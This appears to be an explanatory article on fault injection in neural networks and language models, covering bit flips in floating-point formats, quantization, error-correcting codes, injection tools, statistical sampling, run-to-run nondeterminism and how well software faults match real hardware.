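# How neural networks degrade when internal faults are injected

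## What is an internal fault in a neural network?

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting the numbers inside a computing system and measuring what changes. Engineers began doing this to electronic hardware in the 1970s. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, first to image classifiers and later to the language models behind chatbots and software agents. They flip bits in the memory that holds a network, disable some of its parts or round its numbers coarsely, then compare the damaged network's answers with those of the intact one. The older questions, from reliability engineering, are how much damage a network can absorb and whether its performance declines roughly in proportion to the damage (graceful degradation) or collapses at some point. Language models raise a further question because they are trained or instructed to refuse certain requests. A fault might conceivably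 change a model's refusals, or its goals, while the model still seems to work.

### The numbers inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers that do the combining are the weights. Training sets them, and the network then stores them and reuses them for every input. The numbers that flow through the layers are the activations, which the network computes afresh for each particular input. A single unit in a layer computes

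$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n),$$

where each $x$ is an incoming activation, each $w$ is a weight, and $f$ is a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A wrong weight can therefore distort $y$ for every input the network ever receives. A wrong activation distorts only the calculation in which it occurs.

Most language models use the transformer design, a stack of near-identical blocks. Each block contains an attention step, which draws in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. A normalization step before each of these rescales a list of activations to a standard overall size. One common version divides every number by the root mean square of the list. This turns (1, 1, 1, 1000) into about (0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 2), which brings the very large value down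 to an ordinary size but leaves the others close to zero.

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes this process in stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first new token. During decoding, it takes in its latest token, produces the next one, and repeats. At every step it scores each token in its vocabulary, and greedy decoding picks the one with the highest score. If the best token scores 12.0 and the runner-up 9.5, the gap between them, called the answer margin, is 2.5. A fault that narrows this gap without closing it does not change which token is chosen. If a fault changes a token, that token becomes part of the input to every later step.

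To avoid reprocessing the entire text at each step, the model keeps a key-value (KV) cache of intermediate results, called keys and values, for the tokens it has already processed. Many users sometimes share parts of this cache. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, computes the cache for a common opening, such as a standard set of instructions, once and reuses it for every request that begins the same way. A wrong number in that part of the cache can affect all of those requests.

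### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, usually following the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is the cause of a problem, such as a particle strike or a defective circuit. An error is the wrong internal state that results, such as a weight with a flipped bit. A failure happens only when the error makes the system deliver the wrong service, which for a language model might be a wrong answer. Errors often don't cause failures. The system may never use the wrong value, may overwrite it in time, or may have enough redundancy, planned or unplanned, to work despite it. A fault can also lie dormant and produce no error. For example, a bit stuck at 0 does no harm while its correct value is 0.

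Papers on neural networks use these words more loosely. They describe flipping a bit as injecting a fault, although the flipped bit is strictly the error, and many call a flip with a temporary cause a "soft error". In this looser sense, which is now common, a fault is any physical or simulated defect that makes a stored or computed value wrong.

A transient fault has a passing cause, such as radiation or electrical noise, and leaves the hardware undamaged, while a permanent fault stays, often because of a manufacturing defect. Simulations usually represent transient faults as bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes 1 or a 1 becomes 0, and permanent faults as stuck-at faults, in which a bit, wire or unit keeps one value whatever its input (*Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks*, 2019). In *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of object-detection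 networks, the bit flips last while the network processes a single image and the stuck bits persist across many images. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) examines how intermittent faults, which come and go, affect language models during training.

Faults also differ in which number they corrupt. Huang and colleagues model memory faults as flips in stored weights and computation faults as flips in activations. This distinction is separate from the one between transient and permanent faults. A cosmic ray lasts an instant, but if it flips a bit in a stored weight, the weight stays wrong until something rewrites it. A computation fault occurs once, but its effects can persist if the wrong activation ends up in the KV cache or changes a token. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) traces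 examples of both through a model. The corrupted weight produced errors in a whole column of its layer's output, which is one number at every position in the text, while the corrupted activation began as one wrong number at one position.

Internal faults have three broad classes of outcome. A masked fault leaves the model's answer unchanged. Silent data corruption is a wrong result that arrives without a crash or warning. The third class is obvious failure, where the program crashes or the model produces nonsense.

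The boundaries between these classes depend on how researchers measure a fault's effect. On multiple-choice and mathematics questions, Sun and colleagues count a fault as masked if the final answer matches the reference answer, and as silent data corruption if it does not. Strings of meaningless tokens also count as silent corruption, because the machine reports no error, so they split the category into "distorted" and "subtly wrong" outputs. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, use finer categories: bad reasoning in well-formed prose, drift into another language, answers that stop too early, and nonsense tokens. Yamamoto and Matsuura apply a stricter test, comparing each output token by token with the undamaged one. In one of their trials, a single flipped bit changed a suggested name for an atom from "Helium" to "Oxygen" in a passage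 that otherwise read normally. Either name was acceptable, so a reader without the original output would have no reason to suspect a fault.

### How a flipped bit changes a number

Language models commonly store their numbers in BF16 (bfloat16), a 16-bit floating-point format. Floating point is scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and seven bits give the mantissa, which fills in the digits. For ordinary values,

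$$\text{value} = (-1)^S \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{128}\right),$$

where $S$, $E$ and $M$ are the whole numbers that those groups of bits spell out. The number 0.5 is $2^{-1}$, so $S=0$, $E=126$ and $M=0$. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flip its top bit and it becomes 11111110, or 254, and the stored number jumps to $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flip the top bit of the mantissa instead and $M$ becomes 64, which gives 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

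| Bit flipped in 0.5 (BF16) | Result |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.504 |

The flip in the second exponent bit makes the number almost zero. This does far less damage than the flip above it in the table, since a unit adding up thousands of terms loses only one of them. A flip that leaves all eight exponent bits as 1 is worse than one that produces a huge number, because the value becomes infinity or NaN ("not a number", the mark of an undefined result). For example, flipping the top exponent bit of 1.0 gives infinity. Any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN, so it can spread through everything computed afterwards.

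Other formats limit the damage to different degrees. FP16 (float16) also uses 16 bits, but only five are exponent bits, and its largest value is 65,504. The flip that turned 0.5 into $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ turns it into 32,768 in FP16. FP32 (float32) has eight exponent bits and so roughly the same range as BF16. But these are a quarter of its bits, compared with half in BF16, so a random flip is less likely to hit one. Measurements agree with this arithmetic. Huang and colleagues rank the formats, from most to least able to recover from a flip, as quantized integers, FP16, FP32 and BF16. Sun and colleagues tested the three floating-point formats on one model and also found FP16 the most robust and BF16 the most fragile.

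An 8-bit integer has no exponent. Its bits stand for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, so flipping one bit changes the number by at most 128 steps, which happens when the top bit flips. The size of a step depends on quantization.

### Quantization

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values, usually evenly spaced. The attraction is size: 8 billion weights fill 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. In the conventional scheme, the quantizer turns a weight $w$ into an integer $q$, and the network later converts $q$ back into an approximate weight $\hat{w}$:

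$$q = \text{clip}\big(\text{round}(w/s) + z,\; 0,\; 2^b-1\big), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,(q - z).$$

Here $b$ is the number of bits, the scale $s$ is the distance between neighbouring values, the zero-point $z$ is the integer that stands for zero, and "clip" moves anything outside the permitted range to the nearest end of it. *NeUQI* (2025) instead lets the zero-point be a fraction, while the symmetric version in the survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) fixes it at 0 and centres the range there. The simplest way to choose the scale is to divide the distance between the largest and smallest weight in a group by $2^b-1$, as described in *Enhancing Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models Through Saliency-Aware Partial Retraining* (2025).

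If a group's weights run from −1.27 to 1.28, 8-bit quantization uses a scale of 2.55/255 = 0.01 and a zero-point of 127. A weight of 0.503 is stored as 50 + 127 = 177 and decoded as 0.50, a rounding error of 0.003. *OneComp* (2026), a paper on model compression, notes that this error cannot exceed half a step (here 0.005) unless clipping occurs. With 4 bits, the same group needs a scale of 0.17, which raises the limit to 0.085. A weight of 0.42, which the 8-bit version stores exactly, is decoded as 0.34.

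Flipping the top bit of the stored 177 turns it into 49, which changes the weight from 0.50 to −0.78, a shift of 128 steps or 1.28. That is a serious error for one weight, but it is far smaller than $10^{38}$, and Sun and colleagues say this is why the quantized models they tested withstood flips better than the BF16 original. However, the error is limited in this way only when the flip hits a stored integer. All the weights in a group share one scale, and if the scale is a floating-point number, a flip in its exponent would rescale the entire group at once.

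Rounding puts a small error in nearly every weight, whereas a bit flip changes only one weight among billions but may change it by around $10^{38}$. Small errors of both signs partly cancel when a unit adds up its inputs, at least if they are unrelated to one another, but they cannot offset an error that large. Rounding is also a choice engineers make, and it gives the same result every time. If it belongs in the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues at all, it is one of the deliberate, nonmalicious faults, which they attribute mostly to trade-offs.

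### Error-correcting codes

Many flips never reach the network because the memory has an error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra bits to let the hardware repair or report some flips. Each extra bit records whether a selection of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. For example, four data bits, a, b, c and d, might have three check bits that cover the selections abd, acd and bcd. If a flips, the checks on abd and acd no longer match the data, but the check on bcd still does. Only a belongs to exactly those two selections, so the memory controller flips it back. Another extra bit records whether the total number of 1s is odd or even. Two flips cause mismatches in the checks but don't change whether the total is odd or even, so the controller can report a double flip but not repair it. Standard server memory does this with 8 extra bits for every 64 bits of data. The code can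 fail when three bits flip, because the controller can mistake them for a single flip and change the wrong bit.

ECC coverage varies in practice. Yamamoto and Matsuura report that graphics processors with GDDR memory commonly leave ECC off by default, and Huang and colleagues add that some on-chip storage lacks full coverage. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, assume that ECC protects all the memory, so they inject only double flips there. ECC also doesn't help with computation faults, because if a multiplier produces a wrong number, ECC only protects that wrong number once it is stored.

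### Why engineers inject faults

The bit error rate is the share of stored bits that have flipped to the wrong value. Wen and colleagues give $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-11}$ as typical for ECC-protected memory in data centres. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights contains 128 billion bits, so even the higher rate means only one or two flipped bits in the whole model. Researchers would learn little by waiting for such rare faults, especially since many would have no noticeable effect. Injection lets them choose where and when the damage occurs and how much there is (the dose). *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* uses fault rates above those reported for large training systems so that its stress test yields results in a practical time. Control over the damage also allows fairer comparisons. To find out whether the pattern of a change to the weights matters,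 or only its size, a researcher can apply a matched perturbation, an artificial change of the same size in a different pattern.

The practical motive is usually to reduce the overhead of protecting networks from faults. Sun and colleagues note that traditional safeguards such as redundancy and checkpointing can substantially reduce speed and increase power use. Engineers who know which parts of a network are sensitive to faults can protect only those parts. Huang and colleagues tried this with checksums, which test whether a matrix multiplication is correct. They covered less than a third of the matrix arithmetic in three language models and recovered 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy lost to injected faults.

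## How is a fault-injection experiment run?

Comparing a damaged network with an intact one on a single input shows little, because the fault may have landed somewhere harmless. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison thousands of times with faults in random places. Huang and colleagues, for example, built a tool called LLMFI to do this in their study of language models.

### One trial, step by step

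Suppose the input is a multiple-choice science question and the fault is a single bit flip in an activation. The user specifies both in a configuration file, along with the model's name.

The model first answers the question without a fault, in what engineers call the golden run. Say it answers "B". Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, so a different answer in a later run could come from chance rather than the fault. LLMFI avoids this by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

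LLMFI then needs a location, a bit and a time for the fault. Huang and colleagues had it pick a random transformer block and a random part of that block, such as one of the matrix multiplications in the attention step. The bit can also be random, or the user can choose it. LLMFI can inject the fault while the model processes the prompt, while it produces the first new token, or during a later decoding step. The first two normally happen together in prefill, but LLMFI separates them by processing the last prompt token again on its own. Researchers can then distinguish damage to the KV cache from damage to the start of the answer.

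The model now runs again on the same question. LLMFI is built on PyTorch, a neural network library, and injects the fault through a hook, a small function that PyTorch executes whenever a chosen part of the network runs. The hook flips a bit either in an activation that the part has just produced or in a weight that it is about to use. The rest of the network runs as usual with the wrong number, and the fault either fades out or spreads.

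If the damaged model still outputs "B", the fault was masked. If it outputs "C", the result is silent data corruption. Outputs from other tasks take more work to check. For mathematics, a script extracts the final answer from the text, and for programming, the researchers run the generated code against a set of tests.

Finally, the tool removes the fault by restoring the original value. Otherwise a flipped weight would carry over, and the next trial would measure two faults at once. Huang and colleagues injected ten faults per question for each combination of model, fault type and stage, and the whole study took about 3,000 GPU hours. Injection itself accounted for very little of that time. One model took 780 to 840 milliseconds per question without LLMFI and 870 to 920 with it.

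### Earlier tools

Most earlier injectors targeted image classifiers. TensorFI works with Google's TensorFlow library and PyTorchFI with PyTorch. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (Beyer, Morozov and colleagues, 2020) introduced two more. InjectTF copies the network and makes selected operations in the copy, such as additions, sometimes return a corrupted result. InjectTF2 works on whole layers. It saves the output of the layer under test and restarts from there for each new fault, which avoids recomputing the earlier layers but can take 100 gigabytes of memory.

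PyTorchFI used hooks to corrupt activations and could also change weights directly, before the run. Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023) extended it in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* to draw all the faults in advance and save them. Researchers can then apply the same faults to a second model, or to a version of the first with added protection. *MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool of the same name that moved the settings into a separate file, so that users need not edit the network's code, and added "observers" that count how many internal values a fault has changed. LLMFI combines hooks and a configuration file, and also lets users choose the stage of text generation at which faults are injected, a choice that doesn't arise for a network that classifies an image in one pass.

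All of these tools change numbers in software without simulating the chip underneath. According to the MRFI paper, hardware-level simulation takes tens to thousands of times the normal running time. Working in software therefore makes large experiments practical, but the injected faults may not resemble real ones.

### Why researchers sample faults

One way to measure a network's resilience is to inject every possible fault. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues did this for two small image classifiers in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (2023). ResNet-20 has 268,346 weights of 32 bits each, and every bit can be stuck at 0 or 1, which makes 17,174,144 possible faults. Testing them all took about 37 days, and testing the 141 million possible faults in MobileNetV2 took about 54 days.

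Testing every possible fault is infeasible for a language model. Flipping each of the 128 billion bits in an 8-billion-weight model would take about 4,000 years at one second per flip, even if the model were tested on only one question. Activations add more possible faults because they differ for every input and token.

Researchers therefore test a random sample, much as pollsters do with voters. The standard method in this field comes from *Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle and colleagues, 2009), which dealt with integrated circuits. If there are $N$ possible faults, the number to inject is

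$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}.$$

Here $e$ is the acceptable margin of error, $t$ depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95 percent, 2.58 for 99 percent), and $p$ is the probability that a fault causes a failure. Nobody knows $p$ before the experiment, so the usual choice is 0.5, which makes $p(1-p)$ as large as possible and therefore gives the largest sample. When $N$ is very large, the formula reduces to

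$$n \approx \frac{t^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.01^2} = 9{,}604$$

for a margin of one percentage point at 95 percent confidence. The size of the network hardly matters. ResNet-20 needs 9,599 injections and the 8-billion-weight model needs 9,604. Precision is what costs money: a margin of 0.1 points would take about 960,000 injections in the large model.

The formula assumes that trials are independent and that every trial has the same chance of failure. The independence assumption is less accurate when researchers inject many faults on the same question, because if the model barely preferred its original answer, many different faults will change it. Researchers therefore learn less from ten injections on one question than from one injection on each of ten questions.

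The assumption of equal chances causes more trouble. It is harmless if the aim is a single failure rate for the whole network, but many papers have used the same sample to decide which layer or bit is most vulnerable. Ruospo and colleagues show that the sample can be too small for this. At 99 percent confidence, the formula gives 16,625 injections for ResNet-20, of which only 27 fall in the first layer, far too few to estimate that layer's failure rate to within one percentage point. Sampling every bit position in every layer separately fixes the problem but takes 4.9 million injections. They cut this to 207,837 by using smaller samples for bits that barely change a weight's value, and the estimates for each layer were still within 0.08 percentage points of the exhaustive results on average.

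*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) also takes into account the value that the fault hits. As the flips in 0.5 and 1.0 showed, the same bit can matter more in one number than in another. TreeFI divides a layer's values into ranges within which a given flip has a similar effect, and injects most faults into ranges that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict. It then weights each range's failure rate by how often its values occur. If 90 percent of values lie in a range where no flip causes a failure, and 10 percent in a range where a fifth of flips do, the overall rate is 2 percent. For activations in ResNet8, a small classifier, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for the earlier method. Its estimates stayed within one point of an exhaustive test. Bires and colleagues tested only image classifiers with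 32-bit numbers, so it is unclear how well these reductions carry over to language models.

### Rare failures

A margin of error of one percentage point is useful if a fifth of faults cause failures, but nearly useless if only one in a thousand does. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a failure rate estimated at 0.16 percent with a margin of five points. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.16 percent, and the upper end would be alarming in a safety-critical system.

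If a failure never appears in $n$ trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the "rule of three." If the failure has probability $p$, the chance of missing it $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large. So 9,604 injections without a dangerous answer show only that fewer than about one fault in 3,200 produces one. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require three million trials without a dangerous answer.

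A good average is therefore weak evidence about rare failures. If one fault in 20,000 made a model give dangerous medical advice, an experiment with 9,604 random faults would have a 62 percent chance of missing it. Even if the failure appeared once, average accuracy would barely change. The results also apply only to the kinds of faults and inputs sampled. A million trials on science questions without a failure would be weak evidence of how the model would handle medical questions.

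### What to measure

Accuracy is the usual measure for questions with a right answer, but a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without the starting score. In one of the LLMFI experiments, computation faults during the first token lowered one model's score on science questions from 85.20 to 81.76 percent and another model's score on difficult mathematics from 13.07 to 11.22 percent. The science score fell by more points, 3.44 against 1.85, but the mathematics score lost a larger share of its starting value. Normalized performance, the faulty score divided by the fault-free score, was 0.96 for science and 0.86 for mathematics. This measure makes different tasks easier to compare, but it also magnifies noise when the starting score is low. Huang and colleagues found that faults had little measurable effect on a multilingual test where the intact models were scarcely better than guessing,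 and they reasonably treat this as a weakness of the test.

Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. If a fault turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although ten answers changed. Comparing each answer with the golden run avoids this problem. Bires and colleagues count any change in a classifier's top choice from the golden run as a failure, whereas the 2023 experiments on ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 judged whether a fault was critical by whether the top choice was correct. The two approaches give different numbers for the same damage. Beyer and colleagues got better scores when they compared a faulty network with its own golden run than with the true labels, because the intact network always agrees with itself but gets only about 96 percent of the labels right. According to the MRFI paper, the field has no standard metrics, and many papers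 don't make clear how they quantized the network they tested. Failure rates from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

Translations, summaries and other open-ended text have no single right answer. Researchers can measure how closely the output resembles a reference text, for instance by counting shared words and phrases. Such scores catch gibberish easily but measure meaning poorly. For example, removing "not" from "do not take these tablets with alcohol" reverses the instruction, yet nearly every word still matches.

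For safety, the more relevant quantity is the harm per changed answer. The probability that a fault leads to harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{answer changes}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{answer changes}),$$

where the last term is the share of changed answers that are harmful, assuming the original answers were harmless. If 2 percent of faults change the answer and one changed answer in a hundred is harmful, one fault in 5,000 causes harm. The two terms can move independently. Protecting a network might halve the number of changed answers while leaving the harmful ones untouched. The difficulty is that someone has to judge the harm, and a strict token-by-token comparison cannot do it, because it also counts harmless changes such as the swap of "Helium" for "Oxygen".

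### Answers that change without a fault

Greedy decoding removes the deliberate randomness from a language model, but the output can still vary because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, where the next number that can be represented above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a result that rounds back down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 then leaves it at 1.0.

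The order of addition can depend on what other users are doing. Serving software processes several requests together as a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics processors split up sums differently depending on the size of the input. The processor itself need not behave randomly, since Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that a processor can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get identical bits. According to a summary of the paper on OpenAI's community forum, the researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times through the serving program vLLM and got 80 different completions. When they forced the software to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

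Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four models with 7 to 8 billion weights under 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The worst case was a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations in BF16 and zero in FP32. The test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so this deviation amounts to about three problems. The results on MATH500, a larger set, are more convincing. Over 90 percent of the reasoning model's responses diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Most of these differences did not affect the final score, whose standard deviation in BF16 was about one point.

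The results are this sensitive because the model's top candidate words can have close probabilities. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, but under another configuration "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. Using FP32 throughout would largely solve the problem but double memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues suggest storing weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the Thinking Machines fix slows matrix multiplication by about 20 percent and still gives different results on different types of processor. It proposes stricter arithmetic rules that make the results identical across processor types.

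Serving software can make an even larger difference. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the weights, prompts and hardware fixed and processed one request at a time. One model scored 78.47 percent on school mathematics problems with the reference software, Hugging Face's Transformers library, and 61.87 percent with another program, Ollama. Their answers differed in 27.37 percent of cases. Much of this gap came from two differences unrelated to rounding. Ollama silently added an extra token to the start of the prompt, and by default it penalized the model for repeating itself, which is a poor setting for mathematics. Switching off only the penalty recovered 11.67 points.

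Rounding still affected results after such settings were accounted for. For example, turning off the reuse of cached prompts in Ollama raised the same model's score on a set of 198 science questions by 3.54 points, a net gain of seven correct answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this effect with each request running alone, so other users' requests cannot be the cause. Reusing the cached opening of a prompt changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, which changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding.

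The golden run and the faulty run should differ only in the fault. If their batch sizes also differed, the comparison would mix the effect of the fault with the effect of batching. Even the way LLMFI splits up the prompt could alter the rounding, so the golden run should go through the same steps with the injection switched off. Repeating the golden run then shows how much variation remains. Suppose two fault-free runs disagree on 50 of 1,000 answers, and a faulty run disagrees with a fault-free one on 70. It would be wrong to attribute all 70 to the fault, since about 50 would be expected without it.

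Random variation between runs is a fairly small concern for LLMFI. It runs on the Transformers library, which gave Pape and colleagues the same score on the science questions in all twelve repeats for every model they tested, while vLLM's score varied for several. On multiple-choice questions the first token settles the answer, so a fault injected later should have no effect, and in LLMFI's data accuracy on one such test moved by only about 0.1 points. The largest average drops that Huang and colleagues report are around 5 points, well above that noise. Smaller effects deserve more suspicion, especially in studies that compare scores from different machines or programs.

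Serving software can also affect refusals. When Pape and colleagues tested a model with prompts designed to get around its refusals, its vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points depending only on which program served it. A researcher who compared an intact model on one program with a damaged model on another could easily mistake a difference that large for the effect of a fault.

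## Do injected faults resemble those of real machines?

LLMFI flips one bit in one number, but a real fault can affect many calculations. A stray particle may hit the circuit that schedules 32 calculations at once on a graphics processor (GPU), and a worn multiplier may give wrong results on and off for months. To find out how much these differences matter, researchers have injected faults closer to the hardware, exposed working chips to radiation, and examined GPUs that went wrong in data centres.

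### Four levels of injection

| Level | What it captures | What it leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model software | Errors in any chosen weight or activation | Chip layout, control circuits, most crashes | Little more than a normal run |
| GPU instructions | Errors in addresses and other bookkeeping, including crashes | Schedulers, queues and other hidden circuits | Moderate, on a real GPU |
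| Simulated circuits | Every register at every tick of the clock | Chips whose makers keep the design secret | 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than software |
| Chip in a neutron beam | The whole chip and real particle strikes | Where the error began | Time at a particle accelerator |

Instruction-level tools such as NVBitFI change the result of one machine instruction while the program runs. The wrong number may be part of an activation or a memory address, and a wrong address often crashes the program. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to language models in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*. They point out that model-level tools also miss GPU optimizations such as operator fusion, which combines several steps of the calculation into one.

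Circuit simulation shows how an error spreads from a single register, but it is extremely slow. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, cite an estimate of 480,000 hours, or about 55 years, for one of their matrix-multiplication experiments. Omland, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators*, present a faster compromise. Their software does the multiplication at full speed and then changes only the part of the result that a given hardware fault would have corrupted. They ran hundreds of thousands of simulations within hours on an ordinary processor.

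Testing a chip in a neutron beam requires no assumptions about where faults occur, because the beam strikes the entire chip. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos, Sastry Hari and colleagues (2021) ran programs in a beam for 1,224 hours, which they equate to more than 13 million years of natural exposure. They kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs so that two faults would rarely coincide. But researchers see only the final output, so they cannot tell which circuit a neutron hit. A beam also reproduces only radiation damage, not wear or manufacturing defects.

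### How well software faults match the hardware

A chip that runs neural networks saves time by reusing numbers. It might load a weight into a register and use it for 16 outputs before fetching it again. If a bit flips in that register, up to 16 outputs are wrong. A model-level tool that flips the same bit in the stored weight corrupts every output that depends on that weight, possibly thousands.

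He, Balaprakash and Li corrected for this in *FIdelity* (2020). Their method uses a high-level description of a chip to determine which outputs depend on each flip-flop (a circuit that holds one bit), then corrupts exactly those outputs in software. They tested it on NVDLA, an accelerator with a public design from Nvidia, by injecting 60,000 faults into a circuit simulation of six network layers. Of these, 10,028 had some effect. In 8,262 cases the fault hit a flip-flop that carried data, and the software version reproduced the same wrong outputs and values every time. Another 138 faults hit local control circuits. For these, the software identified the affected output but not its value, because it substitutes a random number.

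The remaining 1,600 or so hit global control circuits, such as a register that stores the size of a layer. FIdelity counts all of these faults as failures instead of modeling them in detail. This slightly overestimates failures, because about 9.5 percent of the faults injected there did no harm. For faults in data circuits, the validation is very strong, but it covers only brief flips in one fairly regular chip design, and GPUs are more complicated.

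After validating the method, He and colleagues ran 46 million software injections on four image networks and a translation model. They estimated that NVDLA's unprotected flip-flops would cause more than 9.5 failures per billion hours of use. The strictest automotive standard allows fewer than 10 for all the chips in a self-driving car, and this component's share of that allowance is below 0.2. The networks tolerated many faults, but the flip-flops would still need protection to meet the standard.

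*Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) used FIdelity to check the common model-level tools by estimating a network's average accuracy after a fault. For AlexNet, an image classifier, the method used in PyTorchFI and TensorFI gave an accuracy loss of 0.7 percent, while the *Thales* method gave 11.4 percent. The *Thales* estimates for two other networks came within 1.6 percent of full circuit simulations, although those simulations used only 20 images per network.

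Most of the gap comes from control circuits, which the common tools ignore. Global control flip-flops make up 11.3 percent of the flip-flops in NVDLA, and Tyagi and colleagues assume that a fault in one usually crashes the accelerator and leaves no answer. Losing the answer in about a tenth of cases is enough to explain a drop of around 11 percent. Some weights and activations also stay in the hardware longer than others, which makes them more likely to suffer a fault, but the common tools treat them all as equally likely to. In the object detector YOLOv3, a weight in the first convolutional layer was about 60 times as likely to be hit as one in the twelfth.

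Reuse has the opposite effect. When Tyagi and colleagues left out global control faults, they estimated slightly less damage than the common tools, which assume that a bad weight affects every output. The factor of 16 in the headline result therefore comes mainly from a class of severe faults that model-level tools omit, not from understating the harm of a wrong weight. Whether those faults would be silent is less certain. In the FIdelity simulations, only 72 of them ended in a time-out, and the others produced wrong values, often in large numbers.

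For GPUs, the best check on injected faults is to expose the hardware to a neutron beam. In their 2021 study, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues predicted error rates by combining instruction-level injection with beam measurements of individual circuits. Most predictions for silent errors were within a factor of five of the rates the team measured for whole programs, and 25 of the 38 were too low. Predictions for crashes were too low by orders of magnitude, because most crashes began in circuits that the injectors could not reach.

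In the 2022 beam tests, one neutron usually corrupted several entries in the output of a matrix multiplication, sometimes along a line or in a rectangle, whereas an injected bit flip always corrupted one. GPUs run calculations in groups of 32, called warps, and a fault in a shared circuit can spoil the whole group. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore added faults that replaced a value in every member of a warp with zero or a random number. With this mixture, the share of silent errors that changed what YOLOv3 detected was close to the 21 to 27 percent seen in the beam. Single flips alone understated this share by a factor of 3.5 in 16-bit arithmetic and 8.7 in 32-bit arithmetic. However, the injections used only images on which the beam had already caused serious errors, so the close match is less impressive than it looks.

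### Why some studies flip two bits

Some researchers, including Sun and colleagues, flip two bits of the same weight because ECC would repair a single flip. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because ECC still detects a double flip, and on the GPUs in the beam tests, detecting one stopped the program. A double flip in protected memory should therefore cause a crash rather than leave the model running with a wrong weight. If ECC is switched off, single flips are more natural to test.

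The beam results fit this account. In the 2021 tests, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues measured up to 21 times as many silent errors with ECC off as with it on, but turning it on raised the crash rate by as much as five times. Users can turn ECC on or off on both data-centre GPUs tested, the K40c and V100.

According to Omland and colleagues, protecting a large cache with ECC takes relatively little space, but the small caches beside the arithmetic units can number in the thousands, and protecting them all would reduce performance. Designers therefore leave parts of a chip without ECC. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates* (2020) names unprotected latches, flip-flops and small memories in the GPU's instruction pipelines as the likely main source of silent errors.

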